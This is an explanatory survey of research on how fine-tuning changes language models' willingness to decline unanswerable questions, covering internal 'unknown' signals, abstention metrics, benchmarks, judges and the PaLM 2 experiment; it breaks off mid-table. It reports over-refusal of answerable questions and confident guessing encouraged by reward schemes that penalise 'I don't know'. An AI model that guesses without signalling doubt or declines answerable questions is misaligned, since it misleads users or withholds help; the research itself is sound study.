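# How fine-tuning choices affect language models' ability to decline unanswerable questions

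## What it means for a model to know that it does not know, and how fine-tuning can change it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning means training the model further, after the first and largest round of training, on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a hospital's records or ten thousand trivia questions with their answers. People usually fine-tune a model to get better answers, but the same training can change how often it declines to answer. Researchers call declining to answer "abstention". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, counts a range of replies as abstention, from a plain "I don't know" to one that disputes the question's premise. A model that fails to abstain when it should tends to hallucinate, which means giving a false answer confidently.

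### Unanswerable and unknown questions

A question is unanswerable if no reader could answer it as it stands, because it lacks a premise, rests on a false one, or is about something invented. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) used a problem with a missing premise to train models to abstain. The task is to find the cost of a thirty-six-minute payphone call when the rate drops to twenty cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The last twenty minutes cost four dollars, but nobody can work out the total because the rate for the first sixteen is missing.

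The request "Name one paper written by Josh Batson" has correct answers, since Batson is a real researcher, but the question was unknown to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, put the request to the model in 2025 and reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that it replied that it could not confidently name one.

Unanswerable questions are unanswerable for every model, but which questions are unknown varies from model to model. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how benchmarks handle this difference. Some give every model the same list of questions and treat anything based on Wikipedia as known, because developers train on Wikipedia. This is a rough assumption, since models do not retain everything in their training text. The Idk benchmark instead samples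 several answers to each question from the model being tested, and counts the question as known only if enough of the answers are right. Throughout this research, saying that a model knows a fact means that it reliably produces the fact on request, not that it is conscious.

Fine-tuning can teach a model an answer it didn't know or make it forget one it did. A model that starts answering the Batson question after fine-tuning may therefore have learned something. But fine-tuning cannot make the payphone problem solvable, so a model that starts answering it has become worse at declining unanswerable questions.

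Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour from declining an unanswerable question, although the replies can sound alike. Li and Gu compared how abstention training and safety training change a model's parameters, and found that the directions of the two changes were almost unrelated (a cosine similarity of −0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

### The fact, the signal and the habit

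A model may answer a question it should have declined for any of three reasons. The fact may be missing from its parameters, its internal signal that the fact is missing may be absent or wrong, or it may have the signal but lack the habit of acting on it. Li, Yang and colleagues draw a related distinction between self-knowledge, a model's ability to recognise what it does and does not know, and self-expression, its ability to put what it knows faithfully into words.

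Researchers can locate this signal inside a model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then broke the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into many simpler components, and found some that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. These components also affect whether the model refuses to answer. When the researchers turned up an "unknown" component in the smaller chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about entities it did not know, and it also declined a question about a famous player. Removing the component from the model's weights sharply cut refusals. The effects were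 weaker in a larger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic's team found a matching arrangement in Haiku. Components that promote a "can't answer" reply are active by default in any conversation, and components that respond to familiar names suppress them, so Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan's sport. But when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The familiar-name components had responded to familiarity with Karpathy, even though Haiku did not have the requested fact. When the team suppressed these components strongly enough, Haiku refused instead. The team had to push the components far beyond their natural levels to get such effects, and thinks they are only part of the mechanism.

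A model can recognize that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Qwen3-4B is a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On nearly four in five of the 404 unanswerable questions in Li and Gu's test, its reasoning noted the missing or faulty premise, but in 42.7% of those cases the model still gave an unsupported answer. Li and Gu then trained it for ten updates on the payphone problem alone, moving its token probabilities toward those of an unmodified copy that was prompted to abstain from unanswerable questions. After this training, the model gave an unsupported answer in 4.5% of the cases where its reasoning had noted the faulty or missing premise.

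Before and after this training, Li and Gu used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to check whether the model internally separated solvable from unsolvable questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the probe scored 0.957 before training and 0.955 after. Training changed how the model used this signal but left the signal itself nearly unchanged. A control run supports this interpretation, since the same ten updates produced no improvement when the payphone problem included the missing rate. The trained model also wrongly declined 3.2% of the solvable questions, up from none before training. The result covers only Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions with a missing premise. Li and Gu expect the method to fail for factual errors where the model has no internal trace of uncertainty before training.

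Whether a model declines a question can also depend on the wording. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but answered that it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model declined the direct version and invented a detailed answer to the prefaced one. Its stored facts were the same each time, since nobody had retrained it between the two wordings.

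### From pre-training to a chat model

Developers first pre-train a chat model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In lecture slides on training chat models, Lambert credits this stage with the model's fluency and knowledge of the world. Pre-training gives the model no particular reason to abstain. When Anthropic's team gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual conversation format, so that it worked like a purely pre-trained model, it continued with "pickleball". Naming a sport is a sensible prediction because sentences that begin this way nearly always continue with one.

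Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with the answers they want, and train the model to reproduce those answers. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives each target token a high probability after the ones before it. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the model already knew the answer. In reinforcement fine-tuning there is no target answer. The model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

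Abstention comes largely from these later stages. Asked about Michael Batkin in a normal conversation, Haiku replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure, and Anthropic's team attributes the change to fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's report on Gemma 2, which describes adding data that encourages refusals to reduce hallucination. Wen and colleagues, surveying the field in 2024, found no research on abstention during pre-training. The signal, though, is already present before fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues identified their components in the pre-trained version of Gemma, and the same components controlled refusal in the chat version. Most likely, pre-training produces the signal and fine-tuning connects it to refusal.

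A little more training can also weaken that connection. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which examples in four open models' supervised fine-tuning data most influenced abstention, then rewrote the answers in 2.5% of the data. The models declined more unanswerable questions when the new answers were abstentions, and fewer when they encouraged answering. Rewriting the answers mattered far more than deleting the same examples or counting them double, which had weak and inconsistent effects.

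Reinforcement fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a small model's abstention rate and its accuracy on solvable questions both rose during training. But the same training method can produce different results in different models. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, reports refusal rates of 31.1% in one model and 88.7% in another after both were trained with the same common method, which uses preferred and rejected answers.

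### The choices in a fine-tuning run

Someone who fine-tunes a model first chooses the data and either the target answers or, for reinforcement fine-tuning, the scoring rule. The remaining choices affect how far and how fast the parameters move. They include the number of epochs, or full passes through the data, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. More epochs or a higher learning rate usually move the parameters further from their starting values.

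The practitioner also chooses which parameters to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million parameters, while LoRA with thin matrices whose shorter side is 8 trains 65,536. This limits the kinds of change training can make. According to a summary by Wen and colleagues, Brahman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning for abstention led models to over-refuse (decline questions they could have answered) and to forget general abilities, and that LoRA eased both problems.

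How long to train usually depends on when the model starts to overfit, which means fitting details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Suppose a practitioner trains on 5,000 questions and holds back another 500 as a validation set. The training curve, which plots the loss on the 5,000, falls epoch after epoch. The validation curve, which plots the loss on the 500, also falls at first, perhaps for three epochs, then flattens and starts to climb as the model overfits. Early stopping means ending the run at this point and keeping the copy of the model saved when validation performance was best. Which copy is best can depend on whether the practitioner measures loss or accuracy. Validation accuracy can keep improving after the loss has started to rise, because the loss also rises when the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

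The validation set normally comes from the same source as the training data. If that source is a list of questions with answers, every validation question has an answer, so the score used by the stopping rule doesn't measure whether the model declines unanswerable questions. Two saved copies with identical validation scores may respond differently to the payphone problem. The stopping rule may even favor a copy that guesses over one that abstains, because on an answerable question "I don't know" scores no better than a mistake, while a guess is sometimes right.

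Such a rule can miss large gains on unanswerable questions. Over the ten updates, Li and Gu's Qwen3-4B improved from 47.0% to 86.1% on these questions, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. A practitioner who watched only the solvable questions would have preferred the untrained model. The stopping point also matters for abstention itself. Li and Gu's smallest model reached 80.4% on the two kinds of question combined after four updates, but had dropped to 73.1% by the tenth. Luo and colleagues likewise found that some of their rewritten answers had a large early effect that faded with further training, while the effect of others kept growing.

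### The behaviour-cloning conjecture

Well before most of these experiments, several researchers argued that supervised fine-tuning might itself cause hallucination. Leo Gao put the case in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Behaviour cloning is training a model to imitate demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning is an instance of it. The trouble starts when the demonstrator knows something the model does not. Call the missing information $h$. The best available imitation then gives each action $x$ the probability

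$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Drawing an action from this distribution amounts to guessing a value of $h$ and then acting as if one had observed it. If an expert never hedges, and a model that imitates the expert perfectly puts 60% probability on one answer and 40% on another, the model outputs the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Its answers never express uncertainty, because the expert's never did. Gao was particularly worried that nothing in the output reveals the guess.

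John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. He described the pre-trained model as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a procedure that reads from it. If the store links Star Wars to science fiction, training on a question about the film's genre teaches the model to report a stored fact. If the store lacks the title of the Han Solo spin-off, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to answer without having the fact. Training on wrong answers could teach it to withhold facts it does have. Schulman also predicted that small models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has more facts stored than they do.

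Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out at length the argument that training a model on an answer it does not know can teach it to make things up. This happens if the model generalises from the example. It may instead memorise only that question and answer, which does little harm or good. The people who write the training answers cannot avoid such cases because they do not know what the model knows.

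One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, the supervised models hallucinated less than both the purely pre-trained models and those given further reinforcement training. Another reader replied that the figure pooled models of different sizes, and that the advantage over reinforcement training held only for the largest. The comparison with pre-trained models is evidence against any claim that supervised fine-tuning always makes hallucination worse. It is weaker evidence against the narrower conjecture, because the InstructGPT data mixed answers the model knew with answers it did not, and the known answers may have helped more than the unknown ones hurt.

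The other objection was to Schulman's picture. If training updates all the weights, it can add "Solo" to the model's store of facts, and the model then reports it like any other fact. The dispute is therefore about how much training on an unfamiliar example stores the fact and how much it strengthens a general readiness to answer. That balance could well depend on the number of epochs, the learning rate and which parameters are updated.

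Gao, Schulman and Goldberg all saw reinforcement fine-tuning as at least part of the remedy, because it scores a model's own answers and can penalise bad guesses. Whether it discourages guessing depends on how the answers are scored. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on joint work with OpenAI researchers, argues that later training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. If a right answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses a point and abstaining scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is right more than half the time. Goldberg suggested a reward roughly like the second and warned that it would be hard to get right. Reinforcement fine-tuning also can't reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it, so Goldberg proposed teaching the phrase by supervised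 training first.

None of the three ran a controlled experiment. Such an experiment has to sort the training facts by what the model already knew, then vary the share of unfamiliar ones while keeping the rest of the training the same. Gekhman and colleagues first did this in 2024 with Google's PaLM 2.

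## How abstention is measured, and how the measures mislead

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 70 right and 30 wrong. After fine-tuning, it gets 65 right and 10 wrong, and declines 25. Its accuracy has fallen by five points, but its wrong answers have fallen by two-thirds. Whether the training helped depends on how much a declined question is worth, and that value differs across the common scores.

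### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$c = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all}}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{answered}}.$$

In the example, coverage fell from 100% to 75% and risk from 30% to about 13%.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show why both numbers are needed. Model A answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while Model B answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.

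| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95% | 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% |
| Hallucination rate over all questions | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% | 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% |

Model B has higher accuracy, and Model A has a lower hallucination rate. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it the same as a right one. Another common score, accuracy minus hallucination rate, places it halfway between the two. None of these scores shows which model is better at choosing what to decline. If Model B answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, it might or might not also get 99% of them right. It could also halve its hallucination rate to 4% by withholding half its answers at random, but its risk would stay at 10%.

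A fair comparison therefore holds coverage fixed. This is easy when each answer comes with a confidence score, because researchers can withhold every answer below a threshold and then move the threshold. Take five answers that run, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. If the model gives only the first, its risk is 0. As it gives more of them, the risk goes to 0, 1/3, 1/4 and finally 2/5. Plotting these values against coverage produces the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it,

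$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc,$$

is the average risk over all levels of coverage. Here it is about 0.20. Had both wrong answers come last, it would be 0.13.

A smaller area under the risk-coverage curve can mean that the model ranks its answers better or that it answers more questions correctly, since the curve always ends at the error rate for answering everything. Zhang and colleagues split risk into these two components. A related score, the prediction-rejection ratio, compares the model's ranking with a random one and a perfect one.

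A model that has learned to say "I don't know" by itself has no threshold to adjust, so it gives only one point on the risk-coverage plot. Zhang and colleagues set an ordinary model's threshold to give the same coverage as such a model, then compare the two models' risk.

### Calibration and sorting

Confidence scores have measures of their own. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. If a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and gets seven right, and ten at 0.6 and gets eight right, then

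$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.7 - 0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.8 - 0.6| = 0.20.$$

The measured error depends on how the answers are binned. If one bin held all twenty answers, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75 and the error would be zero, even though the model was right more often when it was less confident.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures sorting. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If the right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so

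$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{3}{4} = 0.75.$$

A score of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated but useless for sorting right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Conversely, a model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one sorts them perfectly, but it is severely overconfident if half its answers are wrong.

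Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For abstention, however, AUROC seems more useful than calibration, at least when a practitioner can choose the threshold on held-out questions with known answers. The overconfident model would then decline every question it was going to get wrong. Calibration matters more when a user reads "I am 90% sure", or when there are no labelled questions for setting a threshold.

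Developers don't routinely report either measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Anyone checking whether fine-tuning damaged a model's calibration will usually have to measure the original model too.

### The Refusal Index

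A model's confidence score and its decision to decline can disagree, so a good AUROC does not prove that the model declines the right questions. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Refusal Index, which applies the idea of sorting to the refusals themselves. The index is the Spearman correlation, across questions, between the model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the questions, so the index equals 1 if both probabilities rank the questions identically and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

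The index uses only the order of the questions, which is meant to keep it from depending on how often the model refuses. For example, an instruction to be more cautious may raise the chance of refusal on nearly every question. If the order stays the same, the index doesn't change, but accuracy and hallucination rate do.

A single run shows only whether the model refused, not how likely it was to refuse, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes. In the first, the model may decline; in the second, a new prompt tells it to answer the questions it declined. Suppose it declines 30 of 100 questions, gets 24 of those wrong when forced to answer, and gets 21 of the other 70 wrong, for 45 errors in total. If its refusals were unrelated to its errors, it would get about 45% of the 30 declined questions wrong, or 13 or 14. The method converts the excess errors into a correlation by assuming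 that the tendency to refuse and the tendency to err follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, with one cut-off for refusing and another for being wrong. The cut-offs account for the overall refusal and error rates. Pan and colleagues tried three other distributions, and the normal one fitted best on average.

They then tested five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. The index varied much less across prompts than the usual scores did. Its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 31% for accuracy and 19% for accuracy among answered questions. The figure for Gemma 3 12B was higher, at 23%, so the index is only approximately independent of the prompt. The index also agreed well with an AUROC that required much more computation, using 100 samples per question to estimate how likely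 the model was to answer.

The index works only if the model can get some questions right when forced to answer. Every forced answer to the payphone problem is wrong, so a test made up entirely of such unanswerable problems leaves nothing to rank. Pan and colleagues therefore had to mix questions whose supporting text lacked the answer with an equal number of ordinary Wikipedia questions. The index averaged 0.32 across five models on this mixture, against 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions alone. The model must also follow the instruction to answer, which a heavily fine-tuned model might not do.

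### Sorting questions by what the model knew before

Another approach uses the original model's answers to decide what the fine-tuned model should do. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, call a question known if the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning and unknown if it did not. They then count what happens to each group:

| Before fine-tuning | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Declined afterwards |
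|---|---|---|---|
| Right (known) | Kept the answer | Lost the answer | Over-refusal |
| Wrong (unknown) | No entry | Failed to abstain | Correct abstention |

The table separates harms that a single hallucination rate would combine. A wrong answer to a known question suggests forgetting, and some studies use "hallucination" only for this case. If the question was unknown, the model may only be guessing as it did before fine-tuning.

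But the table assumes that fine-tuning changes the model's responses but not its knowledge. The cell for unknown questions that the model now answers correctly is empty, and An and Xu's formulas leave such questions out. In their own experiment, however, training raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on one dataset from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least a tenth of the questions must have gone from wrong to right. A rival method, R-Tuning, left the model with 40.5% accuracy on the same dataset, yet it got a higher reliability score, 79.0 against 74.3. That score combines answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones, and gives no credit for newly learned answers.

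A less visible problem is that the table classifies declined questions by what the model would have answered before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made the model forget an answer, declining is now correct, but the table counts it as over-refusal. If the model learned an answer and still declines, the table counts this as a correct abstention. Zhang and colleagues do count answers that training corrected or broke, but they too classify declined questions by the original model's answers. Forcing the fine-tuned model to answer the questions it declined, as Pan and colleagues do in their second pass, would show what it knows now.

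### Building questions that nobody can answer

Unanswerable questions, such as the payphone problem, avoid this difficulty, but a model that declines everything would get full marks on them, so they need a control group of answerable questions. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces UnknownBench, which pairs each type of unanswerable question with similar answerable ones.

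The first part of Liu and colleagues' dataset uses invented names. They wrote at least ten question templates for each of several categories, such as animals, medicines and countries, and filled them with made-up or real words. "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" has no answer, while the same question about France does. This gave 2,078 unanswerable questions and 2,072 controls. The second part, taken from an earlier dataset called FalseQA, has 2,365 questions with false premises and as many without. For example, a question about why human blood is colourless has a control about why it is red. For the third part, Liu and colleagues took real search queries and replaced one noun in each with an invented word, so a question about the orange stuff on sushi became one about the orange stuff on a "Wazzasoft".

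The two parts test different things. A model can decline the Eprurg question just because the name is unfamiliar. The question about blood contains only familiar terms, so the model has to detect that the claim is false. Neither part covers cases where the model recognises a person but lacks the particular fact, as Haiku did with Karpathy's papers.

In 2023, instruction-tuned models refused far more unanswerable questions than their base models did. The base version of Llama 2 7B refused 7.4% of unanswerable questions and 7.1% of answerable ones, so it barely distinguished the two. The chat version refused 25.5% of unanswerable questions and 10.1% of answerable ones. For Mistral 7B, instruction tuning raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 7.7% to 53.8%, and of answerable ones from 6.2% to 17.5%. Vicuna 7B, a version of Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning only, refused 27.5% and 10.5%,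 which suggests that the gain did not require reinforcement learning. GPT-4 refused the most unanswerable questions, 65.1%, and 12.1% of answerable ones.

These figures are now dated, and they compare finished models whose training differed in many ways at once. They also provide little evidence of what the base models could detect. Liu and colleagues measured the entropy of each Llama 2 model's next-token prediction after a question. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It differed more between answerable and unanswerable questions in the base models than in the chat models, which fits the evidence from Gemma that the signal is present before fine-tuning.

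Writers of such tests also have to check that their questions are unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets, leaves out one set of search queries because many of those labelled unanswerable could be answered. A model that answered such a question correctly would lose marks.

### Recognising an abstention

All of these measures require a way to tell whether a reply is an abstention. The simplest is string matching, which looks for phrases such as "I don't know". Liu and colleagues used a list of words for abstention, apology and denial, and reported that the results were close to human judgement. String matching misses abstentions that are worded differently. For example, a model asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds might reply "Leopards don't have wings", which disputes the premise without using a stock phrase.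 String matching can also count an answer as an abstention, for instance when a model apologises and then answers.

Fine-tuning makes the first kind of error more serious. If the training data changes how a model words its refusals, a phrase list written for the old wording will miss some of them, and measured abstention will drop even if the model declines as often as before. Fixed answer formats help as long as the model keeps to them. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a detector that looks for phrases such as "false premise" only inside the box where the model puts its final answer, and passes any response without a match to another language model. Pan and colleagues likewise search for an exact marker first, then use a model to find refusals that lack it.

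A language model acting as judge can recognise a wider range of replies, but it also makes mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to develop their judge and half to test it, and compared three models as judges. All three agreed with the human labels 88% or 89% of the time, but their errors differed. Llama 3.1 8B found 83% of the real abstentions, while GPT-4o found 77%. Of the replies each model flagged, 86% were real abstentions for Llama and 96% for GPT-4o. On a test with 100 real abstentions, these rates imply that Llama would report about 97 and GPT-4o about 80. Changing the judge could therefore change a measured abstention rate by about a sixth, even if the model under test stayed the same. The numbers would differ on other data, since the researchers chose their sample to include both hard and easy cases.

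Their judge is also given a label stating whether the model should abstain from the question. The instructions warn that the label may be wrong, but it could still bias the judge toward counting a response as an abstention when the label calls for one, which would make the model look better at abstaining than it is. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* uses the same instructions.

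Other methods are checked against human raters, who don't always agree either. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks with software tools, reports that three raters were unanimous on 91.5% of 200 replies. Its model judge differed from the majority on only four replies, counting each as an abstention when most raters did not. An earlier version of the judge missed partial abstentions, in which the tested model refuses one problematic step and completes the safe ones. Question answering has similar borderline cases. A judge that accepts clear expressions of doubt might count "Possibly 1964, but the records are unreliable" as an abstention, while a search for listed refusal phrases might count it as an answer.

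Replies that hedge and then guess complicate before-and-after comparisons, because fine-tuning on short, confident answers may remove the hedge and leave the guess. A detector that counts hedged guesses as abstentions would then show a drop in abstention, while one that counts them as answers would show no change. Having people label a sample of replies from both the original and the fine-tuned model would show whether abstention had fallen and whether the detector's error rate was the same for both models.

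## Training longer on unfamiliar facts: the PaLM 2 experiment

Much of the advice to stop fine-tuning early to prevent hallucination comes from one experiment, reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on thousands of short factual questions, varying how many of the answers the model already knew and how long they trained it. They wanted to test a conjecture by Gao, Schulman and Goldberg that a model trained on answers it does not know learns to make answers up.

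Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of the 2023 model PaLM 2. They used the base version, which had only been pre-trained. It had not been trained to say "I don't know", so fine-tuning could not weaken a habit of abstaining. Most of the results therefore concern damage to the model's recall of facts from pre-training. The researchers studied abstention only in a smaller experiment, where they replaced some of the target answers with "I don't know".

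### Four degrees of knowing a fact

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata. Wikidata is a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the entry that places Paris in France becomes the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on questions about 12 relations and kept seven others for a later test.

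Before training, the researchers sorted the questions by how well the model could already answer them, using a method they named SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Since a base model does not reliably follow instructions, they put four solved questions of the same type before each new one (a four-shot prompt). They built ten such prompts for every question, each with different random examples. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, where the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, where it draws tokens partly at random. This gave them 170 answers per question.

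| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
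| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The Toledo District question is MaybeKnown because the greedy answer was sometimes Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan, Belize's national capital. For the Benedict question, the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The main accuracy measure required an exact match with the stored answer, so even "Minnesota", the state that contains Hubbard County, would have counted as wrong.

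A question is classed as Unknown if the model failed it 170 times, but the model may still have some trace of the answer. If it had a 1% chance of being right on each sample, 160 independent samples would still all be wrong about a fifth of the time. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three open models. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet a probe reading its activations ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 70% of the factual errors of GPT-5.2, a much newer model, to failures of recall rather than missing facts.

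Training on an Unknown example may therefore sometimes help the model recall a fact it already stores instead of teaching it a new one. The category still worked well for predicting the model's answers. In the single-category and natural-mix training runs described below, no model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

### The model learns unfamiliar facts last

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 examples each, with the share of Unknown examples ranging from none to all. They compared stopping early, after 5 to 10 epochs, based on accuracy on held-out development questions, with training for 50 epochs, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered the same 12 relations but different facts, so memorising training answers could not help.

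When half the training examples were Unknown, the model learned them much more slowly than the Known examples (the other three categories combined). When development accuracy peaked, the model had fitted most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as it fitted the rest. Across the training sets, test accuracy at every stopping point was lower when the share of Unknown examples was larger. The accuracy gap between early stopping and longer training also widened as that share grew.

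Every set was the same size, so sets with more Unknown examples had fewer Known ones, which alone could have lowered accuracy. To check, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on what remained. At early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained with the Unknown examples did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the number of Unknown examples. Fifty epochs on Known examples alone lowered accuracy very little, even with a full-sized set, so the larger drop required both the unfamiliar facts and enough training to learn them.

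The drop in test accuracy was largest when every training example was Unknown, from 37.5% at early stopping to 25.8% after 50 epochs. Almost all of the loss came from facts that the model could recall before. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown test questions, which the model had answered correctly with all ten prompts, and from 52.9% to 36.6% on MaybeKnown questions. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions rose from 6.5% to 12.2%.

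To put a number on the relationship, Gekhman and colleagues recorded accuracy after each epoch for all the training sets and fitted a straight-line formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has fitted so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$).

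To illustrate, suppose that half the training set is Unknown and that at early stopping the model has fitted 90% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. Those are 45% and 5% of the whole set, so the formula gives $36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.05 \approx 39.8$. After 50 epochs the model has fitted everything, and the formula gives $36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4$. The measured accuracies for such a set were 43.0% and 38.8%. Both estimates are therefore two or three points too low, but the predicted fall of 3.4 points is close to the measured 4.2.

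The harm also extended to kinds of facts that were absent from the training data. For the seven held-out relations, the same type of formula has coefficients of +3.2 for Known and −3.0 for Unknown examples. These are less than half the size of the originals, but the fit is even closer ($R^2 = 0.95$). Learning the locations of many unfamiliar places can thus make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer questions in general without having the facts, much as Schulman predicted. But accuracy on unrelated questions would also fall if the training had damaged stored facts more widely, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two explanations. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the decline in newer open models and attributed it mainly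 to interference between similar facts.

### The best-known facts are not the best training data

If unfamiliar facts are at best neutral, training only on the facts the model knows best might work better. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues built a training set from each of the four categories alone and compared the results with those from a set that kept the natural mix.

| Training examples | Accuracy at early stopping | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
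|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
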